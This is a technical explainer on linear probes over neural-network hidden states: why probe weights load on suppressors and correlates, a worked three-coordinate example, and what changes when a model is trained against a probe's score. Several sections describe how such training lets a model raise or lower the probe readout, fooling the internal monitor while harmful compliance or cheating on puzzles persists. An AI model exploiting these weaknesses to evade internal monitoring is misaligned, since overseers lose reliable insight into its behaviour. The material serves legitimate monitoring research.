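# Concept signal and nuisance components in the weight vector of a linear probe, and what moves when the probe's score is optimised

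## Linear probes and the ways their scores enter training

A linear probe is a small statistical model that uses a neural network's internal activity to estimate how strongly a concept, such as toxicity or dishonesty, is present. Researchers first used probes to study and monitor networks. Some now also use the probe's score as a training signal, so that the network changes in whatever way raises the score, or lowers it if the concept is unwanted. Researchers disagree about whether the concept itself changes along with the score, and much of the disagreement is about what the probe's weights contain.

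A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state and written $h$ here. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, $h$ has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, but a weighted sum of all the entries often tracks one quite well.

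### Fitting a probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) uses a typical procedure for training a probe. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, reply to toxic internet comments, and a separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They recorded the model's hidden states at every layer as it wrote and averaged them over the tokens of each reply, giving one vector per layer per reply. For each layer, they rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one and fitted a logistic regression to 500 replies, with a penalty on large weights. They kept the probe from layer 20, which did best on validation data.

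The fit yields a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. The probe's score for a hidden state, its readout, is

$$r = w\cdot h + b.$$

Logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) instead uses a hinge loss, which penalises each example until its score is on the correct side of zero by a margin. It also scores single tokens, giving each one the label of the whole answer. Both losses favour whatever weighted sum separates the labelled examples. The resulting weight vector, called a filter, need not point in the direction the hidden state moves when the concept changes, which is called the pattern. The rescaling step also affects the weight vector's direction, because undoing it divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. A coordinate that hardly varies can therefore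 end up with a large weight in the original units.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn example with the concept scores higher than a randomly drawn example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the probe usually scores examples with the concept lower than those without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.30 for one probe after a long training run, meaning that it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

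AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, even if every example crosses the probe's threshold. The readout can therefore change a lot while AUROC stays the same, which matters when an experiment reports only one of them.

The other common way to get a direction is the difference of means, which requires no optimisation. It is the average hidden state of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. As with a probe, the inner product of this direction with a hidden state serves as a readout. For an image network, Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on a water background and a land background, then subtracted the mean hidden state for land from the mean for water. Since the same birds appear in both groups, the background accounts for the difference. Harmful and safe answers to questions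 are less closely matched, because they may also differ in length or tone, and any such difference affects the means. A fitted probe also uses the variation of hidden states within each group, which the difference of means ignores.

### Why train on a readout

Cost is one reason to use a probe's score as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking such claims properly took a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, so they trained probes to predict the larger model's verdicts and used the probe scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This cost roughly a ninetieth as much per rewarded correction. (Their probes use attention to combine hidden states across tokens, so they are not strictly linear.) The work comes from Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and wants to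 use them in training; Fel and colleagues also work there. According to the company's own summary of the project, also titled *Features as Rewards*, about 360 training steps cost $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with the larger model as judge.

Another reason is that the network may already represent the concept. Prasad and colleagues cite evidence that models internally track concepts they cannot accurately put into words. They contrast a probe with a reward model, a full network trained to predict a judge's verdicts. A reward model can fit the same limited data with many different rules, some of which break down under optimisation. A probe has far fewer rules available and starts from concepts the network has already formed. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, goes further. It suggests that if corrigibility (roughly, an AI's readiness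 to accept correction) is a natural concept, developers might find it in the AI's model of the world and point the AI directly at it.

Libon and colleagues are more concerned that outputs are weak evidence. A capable model may learn to produce answers that look right during training without acquiring the intended behaviour, and they suggest this could be harder for the model to do when the training objective covers internal states.

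Training on a probe's score still depends on an outside judge. Gemini supplied the labels for Prasad and colleagues, and a text classifier supplied them for Wehner and Fritz. The researchers use these labels once, to fit the probe, which then scores new examples by whatever features of the hidden state correlated with the labels. Researchers hope these features are the network's own representation of the concept. If they are partly something else, training partly targets that as well.

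### Four arrangements

Suppose a language model with parameters $\theta$ writes a text $\tau$ in response to a prompt $x$. A reader, which may be the same model or another one, processes the text up to token $t$ and produces a hidden state with readout $r_t$. For an unwanted concept, Fel and colleagues define the expected cost as

$$C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(r_t)\right].$$

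Here $\rho$ converts the readout into a non-negative cost, and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later tokens. The expectation is a sum over possible texts of probability times cost. Both factors can depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta C = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(r_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho'(r_t)\,\nabla_\theta r_t\right],$$

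where $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $\tau$. The left-hand term takes the score of each text as given and changes how likely the model is to write it. The right-hand term takes the text as given and changes its score, by changing the hidden state that the reader computes for it. With a fixed probe, the derivative of the readout with respect to the hidden state is simply $w$. The pressure on the hidden state thus points along the whole weight vector, whatever that vector contains.

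Training with gradient through the score uses the right-hand term. In one of their two methods, Wehner and Fritz fine-tune the model on existing comments and add the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary next-token loss. The gradient passes through the frozen probe into the network. Nothing is sampled, so the left-hand term does not arise. Libon and colleagues sample answers from the model and apply the loss $\max(0, 1 + r_t)$ to each token, which is zero when the readout $r_t$ is at or below −1. A second loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless instructions. Fel and colleagues cite this method as an example that keeps both terms, but training on the loss as Libon and colleagues write it differentiates only the scores of answers already sampled.

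With sampled reward, the training program treats the score as a constant and keeps only the left-hand term. Fel and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on number puzzles where the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. They took the highest readout in each attempt, standardised it within a group of 32 attempts, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward for solving the puzzle. They stress that blocking the gradient does not keep the scoring fixed. The hidden states came from the policy, the model being trained, whose parameters change with every update, so the same text can receive a different score later on.

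If a frozen copy of the model processes the text, $\theta$ has no influence on the score of a given text, and the right-hand term is exactly zero. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. A different network can also process the text, as in one variant of the puzzle experiment, which used the hidden states of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on the company's research programme, accepts that naive backpropagation through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, and offers the frozen copy as one remedy.

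Wehner and Fritz's other method also uses a frozen reader, but it involves no reinforcement learning. The original model writes five replies to each comment, and the probe scores them from that model's hidden states. The reply scored least toxic becomes the preferred one, and the reply scored most toxic becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation, a standard fine-tuning method, then raises the probability of the preferred replies relative to the rejected ones.

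However, freezing the reader removes one reason for training on internals. The score now depends only on the prompt and the text, so if the policy computes something that leaves no trace in its text, the frozen copy's hidden states won't reflect it either. This setup is close to an ordinary reward model, except that the score comes from a concept the reader already represents.

Each of these arrangements can also use a refitted probe. After every update, Libon and colleagues pass the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current network and continue fitting the probe from its present weights. In a variant, they discard the old weights and fit the probe from scratch. Refitting is meant to track a concept whose direction drifts as the network changes. With a frozen reader, refitting on the same labelled texts would produce the same probe, so it would change the probe only if the labelled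 texts were new.

### What can change

Let $\Delta h$ be the change that training produces in the average hidden state over some set of inputs, with the probe held fixed. Split it as $\Delta h = a\,d + e$. Here $d$ is the displacement that accompanies one unit of the concept, $a$ is the amount by which the concept changed, and $e$ is all the other movement. The readout then changes by

$$\Delta r = a\,(w\cdot d) + w\cdot e.$$

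The reward depends only on this sum. The question is how much of a change in the readout comes from $a\,(w\cdot d)$ and how much from $w\cdot e$. Algebra alone permits any split, because one number constrains a vector with thousands of entries. Which split results depends on the make-up of $w$ and on which changes the network can most easily make. (Most experiments lower the score of something unwanted instead of raising the score of something wanted; reversing the sign of $w$ turns one case into the other.)

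The same equation describes the hidden states of a frozen reader, which only new text can change. Here $a$ measures how much more of the concept the new text contains, and $e$ covers changes in phrasing, length and style. When the reader is the policy, training can also change $d$ by moving the concept to another direction in the hidden state, so a fixed probe may no longer detect a concept that is still fully present.

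The readout, the concept in the hidden state, and the behaviour need to be measured separately. The readout is easy to compute. For behaviour, researchers have a judge rate the outputs, or count events such as the opening of the forbidden file. The concept in the hidden state is harder to measure because every measurement relies on some other detector. Wehner and Fritz compare the probes used in training with held-out probes fitted on separate data and with new probes fitted after training. Fel and colleagues set out five levels of detector: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe at the same layer, a probe at another layer, and a separate model applied to the input or output. A high AUROC for a refitted probe shows that the network still separates examples with the concept from examples without it, but not how much of the concept the network's typical output now carries,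 which is closer to what $a$ measures.

The probe's score, the represented concept and the model's behaviour can change separately. When Libon and colleagues trained a model by backpropagating through the scores of frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. The concept and the behaviour can also diverge for a good reason. Fel and colleagues point out that a model must recognise that a request is harmful to refuse it, so successful safety training may leave that recognition intact. A concept that barely changes is therefore a failure only if training was meant to change it. This would apply to the harmfulness of the model's own answer, for instance, but not to its recognition of a harmful request.

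There are three competing positions on what changes when a model is trained on a probe's score. The first is that the probe's weight vector lies largely along nuisance components (features that merely accompany the concept, or that cancel noise), so training raises the score mainly along those components and leaves the concept nearly unchanged. The second is that the problem comes from the choice of direction, and that a score based on the difference of means would remove most of it. The third is that the training procedure determines what changes, especially whether a gradient reaches the hidden states that the probe scores.

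## Why a probe's weight vector contains more than the concept

All three positions start from the statistical fact that the best weights for detecting a concept usually do not point in the direction in which the concept moves the hidden state. The standard account comes from neuroscience, where researchers fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains that a measurement channel, such as an electrode or a small volume in a brain scan, can have a large weight without recording any activity related to the task, or a small weight despite recording it. Researchers had often taken a large weight as evidence that the activity at that channel belonged to the task. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

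### Forward and backward models

A forward model describes how a signal produces the data. In the simplest linear case it is $x = a s + \varepsilon$, where $s$ is the signal, $x$ is the vector of channel readings and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The vector $a$ is called the pattern, and its entries give the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. A backward model estimates the signal from the data, $\hat s = w\cdot x$, where $w$ is called the filter. A linear probe is a backward model whose channels are the entries of the hidden state. A surgeon who needs to know which channels carry the signal needs the pattern. Someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient mostly needs an accurate estimate of the patient's mental state, and the filter provides this even if its weights don't show where the signal appears.

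In the smallest example that Haufe and colleagues give, one channel records the signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$, equally large on both channels although the second contains no signal. In another example, the two classes differ in channel 1 and have the same mean in channel 2, while the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 has 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

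They also ran a simulation with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% interference from a single source that partly overlapped with the signal, and 30% random noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached at least 0.96, as did the covariance of each channel with the label. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because they depend on the noise, which differed each time.

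The true pattern in a real recording is unknown, but a single electrical source in the brain produces a smooth, predictable map of voltages on the scalp, so estimated patterns can be checked against such a map. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythmic components from the scalp recording of a person resting with closed eyes, and fitted one source to each. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the map of a single source, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

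### Deriving the filter

Let the concept $c$ be +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, and shift the hidden states so that their overall mean is zero. Write $m$ for half the difference of means, so that the two class means are $m$ and $-m$. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden state within a class, assumed to be the same for both classes. The readout $w\cdot h$ then has class means $\pm\, w\cdot m$ and within-class variance $w^\top B w$. A good probe puts the class means far apart relative to the spread, so it should maximise

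$$J(w) = \frac{(w\cdot m)^2}{w^\top B w}.$$

Setting the gradient with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$B w = \frac{w^\top B w}{w\cdot m}\; m.$$

The fraction is a single number, and rescaling $w$ does not change $J$. Up to scale, then,

$$w \propto B^{-1} m \qquad\text{and}\qquad B w \propto m.$$

The filter is the inverse covariance times the mean difference, and multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the mean difference back.

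This is Fisher's linear discriminant, and several common fitting methods lead to the same direction. Least-squares regression uses the total covariance, $\Sigma = B + m m^\top$, in place of $B$. As Fel and colleagues note, the extra term in $\Sigma w = B w + (w\cdot m)\,m$ only acts along the mean difference, so the direction of $w$ stays the same. If the hidden states are normally distributed within each class, the log-odds of the concept are $2\,(B^{-1}m)\cdot h$, so logistic regression with enough data also finds this direction. Real hidden states satisfy these assumptions only roughly, and a hinge loss or a penalty on large weights also shifts the result. For an actual probe, the formula is best used to explain which way the weights tilt and why.

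Haufe and colleagues proved a more general relation that holds for any filter, however someone obtained it:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot h)}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance of one coordinate with the readout, divided by the variance of the readout. Across the data, $a$ is therefore the average change in the hidden state that accompanies a one-unit rise in the readout. It is exactly proportional to the difference of means for a least-squares probe, and approximately so for penalised or logistic probes. Any noise the probe fails to remove from the readout also affects the computed pattern.

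Fel and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of what each direction maximises. A least-squares probe maximises the squared correlation between readout and label, while the difference of means maximises that squared correlation multiplied by the variance of the hidden state along the direction. A probe can therefore point along a direction in which the hidden state varies little, provided that this variation correlates closely with the label.

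### When the two coincide

If the noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then $B = \sigma^2 I$ and $B^{-1}m = m/\sigma^2$, so the filter points along the difference of means. No direction avoids more of this noise than any other, so the best direction for a probe is the one along which the class means are furthest apart. When the noise is larger in some directions than in others, a probe can separate the classes better by turning away from the noisier directions, even if this makes the gap between the means smaller.

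The filter and the pattern agree for every possible concept only if the noise is isotropic. For one particular concept, it is enough that $Bm$ is a multiple of $m$, which means that noise along the mean difference is uncorrelated with noise in every direction at right angles to it. There is little reason to expect this with thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated. Even uncorrelated coordinates would not be enough unless their variances were equal, because the filter divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance.

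### The same result in neural networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) brought the argument to deep learning in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, where they criticised methods that explain an image classifier's decision by projecting its weights back onto the image. They used a two-dimensional example with the signal along $(1, 0)$ and the distracting source along $(1, 1)$, for which the best weights are $(1, -1)$. In this example, the distracting source alone determines the line on which the weight vector lies, because the two must be at right angles. The weight vector therefore turns whenever the distracting source changes direction, but a change in the signal's direction affects only its length or sign.

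They then tested the neurons of VGG-16, an image classifier. For each neuron, they used a candidate direction to estimate the signal in the input, subtracted that estimate, and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. The better a direction captures the signal, the less accurate this prediction should be. The neuron's own weight vector removed some of the information in the first layer but did hardly better than a random direction in higher layers. Directions computed with the covariance formula did far better in the convolutional layers but left considerable information behind in the final dense layers. The experiment tested weights inside the network rather than probes fitted afterwards, but it shows that the noise in a trained network's hidden states is far from isotropic.

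Interpretability researchers have used probe weights as "concept activation vectors", meaning directions that stand for a concept in the hidden state. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared these weights with the difference of means on datasets where a concept, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, could be added to an image or removed. It took the displacement between an image's hidden states with and without the concept as the true concept direction. The difference of means aligned better with this displacement in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The probe weights more accurately separated images with the concept from images without it. Both results are expected from how the two directions are derived.

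Pahde and colleagues also proved that the filter depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying one coordinate by a factor $\gamma$ multiplies the mean difference in that coordinate by $\gamma$ and divides the weight of an unpenalised logistic probe by $\gamma$. A coordinate on a large scale can therefore dominate the pattern but have almost no weight in the filter. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting improved the alignment of the probe weights in their tests, but the difference of means was still better aligned.

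Early accounts treated everything apart from the concept as one distracting source. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, model the hidden state as a sum of many concepts, plus distracting components and a constant. Each concept has one direction that encodes it and a separate direction for decoding it. In this model, the "noise" for one concept is largely the ordinary content of the hidden state. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this for language models with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. A probe that points along the "cat" direction would also respond to "happy". To read "cat" without responding to "happy", the probe has to be at right angles to the "happy" direction, which tilts it away from the "cat" direction. This overlap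 must increase as a model stores more features relative to its number of coordinates. Consistent with this, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that probe weights in two language models lie far from the pattern.

### Concept, correlate and suppressor

So far the argument separates the filter from the difference of means, but the difference of means may itself contain more than the concept. To see this, write the hidden state as

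$$h = c\,d + g\,q + \eta.$$

Here $d$ is the direction along which the network writes the concept. The variable $g$ is a correlate, a feature that accompanies the concept in the probe's training data without being the concept, and $q$ is its direction. Everything else is in $\eta$. Suppose that $g = \kappa c + \xi$, where $\kappa$ measures how closely the correlate follows the concept and $\xi$ is its independent variation. Half the difference of means is then

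$$m = d + \kappa q.$$

The filter's weights are the sum of a part along $d$, a part along $q$, and a remainder perpendicular to both. If $d$ and $q$ overlap, the split between their parts is partly a matter of convention, but the remainder is the same either way. The remainder adds nothing to the gap between the class means and improves the probe only by cancelling noise. It corresponds to the weights on suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the concept but share noise with features that do. The parts along correlates and suppressors together make up the nuisance component.

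The concept and the correlate both receive weight because their averages differ between the classes. Fitting uses only hidden states and labels, which don't show which of the two the label was meant to describe. If their noise is independent, each gets weight in proportion to its mean difference divided by its variance, so a clean correlate can get more weight than a noisy concept. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives watermarks as an example from image classification. If a watermark happens to appear mostly on images of one class, a classifier can use it, and will do worse on new images that lack it.

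Suppressors receive weight only because noise is correlated. Take a feature that carries the concept with noise of standard deviation $s_1$, and a suppressor with standard deviation $s_2$, and let $\varrho$ be the correlation between their noise. Wilming and colleagues show that the best ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\varrho\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

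The suppressor gets no weight if there is no correlation, but if there is some, its weight can be arbitrarily large when the suppressor varies little. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good predictor corrects for age and therefore gives weight to a variable that is unrelated to the disease.

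Multiplying the filter by the covariance removes the suppressors, because they have no mean difference. In the two-feature case, Wilming and colleagues obtain a pattern entry of exactly zero for the suppressor. The correlate remains, because $\kappa q$ is part of $m$. Haufe and colleagues acknowledged that if two brain processes occur together, the estimated pattern for one will also highlight channels that record the other. But they insisted that a filter, unlike a pattern, can also put large weights on channels unrelated to either process.

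Removing the correlate requires different data. When Fel and colleagues equate the difference of means with the concept's direction, they assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate it. Their matched bird images meet that condition by design, but typical collections of toxic and harmless replies, or of honest and dishonest answers, do not. A researcher can calculate $m$ from such a collection but cannot determine from the same data how much of $m$ is $d$ and how much is $\kappa q$.

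### A worked example

A hidden state with three coordinates is enough to show all of this in numbers. Let $c$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be a noise source with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of $c$. The coordinates are

- $z_1 = c + n + {}$ small noise of variance 0.1, which carries the concept;
- $z_2 = 0.5\,n + {}$ small noise of variance 0.01, which is a suppressor;
- $z_3 = g$, a correlate with mean $0.96\,c$ and variance 0.1 within each class.

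All the small noise terms are independent, as is the variation of $g$ within a class. The concept's own direction is $d = (1, 0, 0)$. The class means are $\pm m$ with

$$m = (1,\; 0,\; 0.96).$$

For the covariance within a class, hold $c$ fixed. The variance of $z_1$ is $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$, and that of $z_2$ is $0.5^2 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The two share $n$, so their covariance is $0.5$. The correlate has variance 0.1 and no covariance with the others. This gives

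$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.26 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper-left block has determinant $1.1\times 0.26 - 0.5^2 = 0.036$. Inverting it and multiplying by the first two entries of $m$ yields

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.036}\begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.2\\ -13.9\end{pmatrix},$$

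and the third coordinate gets $w_3 = 0.96/0.1 = 9.6$. The filter is

$$w \approx (7.2,\; -13.9,\; 9.6).$$

The largest weight in $w$ is on the coordinate that contains no information about the concept, and the smallest is on the coordinate that contains the concept. The cosine of $w$ with the difference of means is 0.65, and with the concept's direction it is 0.39.

Multiplying the unrounded weights by $B$ confirms the relation between filter and pattern. The first entry of $Bw$ is $1.1\times 7.222 - 0.5\times 13.889 = 1$. The second entry, for the suppressor, is $0.5\times 7.222 - 0.26\times 13.889 = 0$, and the third, for the correlate, is $0.1\times 9.6 = 0.96$.

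The weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be understood as using the suppressor, $z_2$, to remove noise from the concept's own coordinate, $z_1$. Subtracting $0.5/0.26 \approx 1.92$ times $z_2$ from $z_1$ removes as much of the noise as possible and reduces the variance from 1.1 to about 0.138. The cleaned coordinate still has a class mean of ±1, so its weight is $1/0.138 \approx 7.2$, by the same rule that gives the correlate $0.96/0.1$. Without $z_2$, $z_1$ would get a weight of only $1/1.1 \approx 0.9$.

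The gain in accuracy is large. If all the noise is normally distributed and the probe predicts the concept from the sign of the readout, the error rates are as follows.

| Readout | Weights on $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Concept coordinate alone | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 17% |
| Difference of means | $(1,\ 0,\ 0.96)$ | 3.9% |
| Concept coordinate cleaned by the suppressor | $(7.2,\ -13.9,\ 0)$ | 0.36% |
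| Correlate alone | $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 0.12% |
| Full filter | $(7.2,\ -13.9,\ 9.6)$ | 0.0025% |

The correlate on its own beats even the cleaned concept coordinate, so a very accurate probe need not have read the concept at all.

Balancing the data would remove only one of the two nuisance weights. If the researcher balanced the examples so that $g$ no longer followed $c$, the third entry of $m$ would fall to zero, and so would $w_3$. The filter would become $(7.2, -13.9, 0)$. Its cosine with the concept's direction would still be only 0.46, because balancing the examples does not remove the noise that $z_1$ and $z_2$ share.

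A penalty on large weights mostly reduces the weight on the suppressor. The penalised version of the calculation, which Haufe and colleagues also give, adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. With $\lambda = 1$, the filter in the example is about $(0.53, -0.21, 0.87)$. The suppressor has lost most of its weight, and the cosine with the difference of means has risen from 0.65 to 0.95. However, the correlate now has more weight relative to the concept than before. As $\lambda$ grows, the filter's direction approaches that of the difference of means, which includes the correlate. Researchers normally choose the penalty for accuracy on held-out data, so how far a given probe has moved toward the difference of means has to be measured.

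The probe's readout can also rise without any change in the concept, which matters once someone optimises it. If the noise source $n$ increases by one unit, $z_1$ rises by 1 and $z_2$ by 0.5, and the readout changes by only $7.22 - 6.94 = 0.28$, because the weight on $z_2$ cancels most of the noise in $z_1$. But if $z_2$ alone falls by one unit, the readout rises by 13.9 while the concept stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* likewise notes that some interventions on a suppressor change a model's output without a corresponding change in the target it predicts. In the data used to fit the probe, $z_2$ rarely moves much on its own, since its independent noise has a standard deviation of just 0.1. The probe's accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show how its readout would change if training moved $z_2$ separately.

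## The case that raising the readout leaves the concept nearly unchanged

In the worked example, lowering the suppressor by one unit raised the readout by 13.9 and left the concept unchanged. According to the first position, training on a probe's score raises it mostly through changes like this one.

1. A probe's weight vector $w$ points largely away from the concept's direction $d$, because much of its length lies along correlates and suppressors.
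2. Training that differentiates the readout moves the hidden state along $w$.
3. When the hidden state moves along $w$, each component of $w$ contributes to the gain in proportion to its squared length.

Therefore most of the gain comes from nuisance components, and the concept barely changes.

No published work seems to contain this argument in full. Premise 1 comes from the statistics of filters and patterns, premises 2 and 3 are calculus, and the conclusion resembles older warnings about optimising against detectors. The conclusion contains two claims, and the premises support only the one about where the gain comes from.

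As the worked example showed, a probe's accuracy is no evidence against premise 1. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a simple illustration. Let $T$ be 1 if a review is positive about the service and 0 if it is not, and let $N$ be the same for the food. The scores $T$ and $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, both separate the two values of $T$ perfectly, so they are equally accurate at detecting $T$. But a network trained to raise the second score can gain $\alpha$ by changing only $N$, from 0 to 1. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a related problem in regression probes, which favour features that interventions show to be unfaithful when they are trained without a penalty on large weights.

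### A step along the weight vector

Suppose first that training could change the hidden state directly. The readout's gradient is $w$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the hidden state by $\eta w$ and the readout by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, w\cdot w = \eta\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The step $\eta w$ raises the readout by $\eta\,\lVert w\rVert^2$, more than any other step of the same length. Its component along the concept's direction $d$ has length $\eta\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $d$, and contributes $\eta\,\lVert w\rVert^2\cos^2\varphi$ to the readout. The concept's share of the gain is therefore $\cos^2\varphi$.

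In the example, the weights $(7.2, -13.9, 9.6)$ have squares of about 52, 193 and 92, so the concept supplies 15% of the gain, the suppressor 57% and the correlate 27%. The concept's share is the square of its cosine with the weight vector, so it shrinks faster than the cosine does. A cosine of 0.39 gives a share of 15%, and a cosine of 0.1 would give 1%.

The distance the concept moves is separate from its share of the gain, and can be measured against the ordinary difference between examples with and without the concept. The average readouts of these two classes differ by $2\,w\cdot m \approx 32.9$. If training moves the average example without the concept along $w$ until its readout has risen by 32.9, the probe scores it like an average example with the concept. But its concept coordinate has risen by only 0.70, which is 35% of the distance of 2 between the class means. If the probe's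 training data contain no correlate, this fraction is exactly $\cos^2\varphi$, so with a cosine of 0.1 the readout could cross the whole gap while the concept covered 1% of it.

Whether training stops at that point depends on the loss. The hinge loss that Libon and colleagues use has zero gradient once the readout passes −1, and the toxicity probability in Wehner and Fritz's loss flattens out as it approaches zero. With losses like these, a small share implies a small change in the concept. If the reward instead keeps growing with the readout, training continues and the concept keeps changing slowly. In the example, the concept has changed by its full two units once the readout has risen by 93, a little under three times the gap between the classes.

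### What a weight update moves

Training changes a network's weights, and the hidden states change as a consequence. Take a single linear layer $h = Wx$, where $x$ is the layer's input. The gradient of the readout with respect to $W$ is the matrix $w x^\top$. After one ascent step on the input $x$, the hidden state of any other input $x'$ has changed by

$$\Delta h' = \eta\,(x\cdot x')\,w.$$

A step computed on input $x$ moves the hidden state of every input $x'$ along the same line, by an amount that depends on how similar $x'$ is to $x$. Whether $x'$ has the concept matters only through that similarity. Suppose the inputs are $\mu + u$ with the concept and $\mu - u$ without it, where $\mu$ is the shared part and $u$ is orthogonal to it. A step computed on an example with the concept moves other such examples in proportion to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2$, and examples without it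 in proportion to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2$. If $\mu$ is ten times as long as $u$, the ratio is 101 to 99, so the step shifts all hidden states almost equally.

A shift of this kind could explain a result from Libon and colleagues, who trained models against frozen probes. The models' hidden states crossed the probe's boundary, but the unwanted behaviour remained. Other movements of the hidden states could also explain this result.

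A uniform shift preserves the differences between examples, so the AUROC stays the same and a refitted probe needs only a new constant term. Later layers may also be able to cancel the shift. Fel and colleagues show this for a related method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden states during training. A linear readout with an adjustable constant term absorbs the added vector, and its best weights do not change. The same reasoning applies to a shift along $w$, so even the part along the concept's direction need not affect the network's output.

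But real training does more than shift everything equally. When Fel and colleagues passed gradients through a harmfulness probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A uniform shift would have left the AUROC unchanged.

In deeper networks, premise 2 is only approximately true. Suppose the input $x$ comes from an earlier linear layer, and training updates that layer while $W$ stays fixed. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top w$, so the update moves $x$ in that direction and the hidden state moves along $W W^\top w$, which can be a very different direction from $w$. If the coordinates of $x$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then $W W^\top$ is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the hidden state, and for a least-squares probe $\Sigma w$ points along the difference of means. The suppressor would then not move at all, because $W$ produces large movements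 in directions where the hidden state varies a lot and small ones where it varies little, and a suppressor gets its large weight because it varies little. Real inputs don't satisfy this assumption exactly, but updates to an earlier layer will still move the hidden state much more easily in some directions than in others.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the movement again includes $w$ because of the residual stream, a running sum that each block adds its output to and passes on to the next block. Fel and colleagues analyse how a transformer relearns a feature after an intervention has removed it, and find that the residual stream carries the training signal unchanged to every earlier block, alongside whatever the blocks in between add to it. The same calculus applies to a probe's score. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream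 after some block affects the hidden state at the probe's layer. Updating that block's output weights moves the hidden state along $J J^\top w$. For the block just before the probe, $J$ is the identity, so the movement is exactly along $w$. For earlier blocks, the movement includes $w$ plus terms from the blocks in between.

Which blocks contribute most must be measured. When Fel and colleagues trained language models not to rely on a sycophancy direction, most of the weight change occurred in the few layers leading up to the penalised one. They penalised the model's reliance on the direction, not a probe's score, so the result is only suggestive here.

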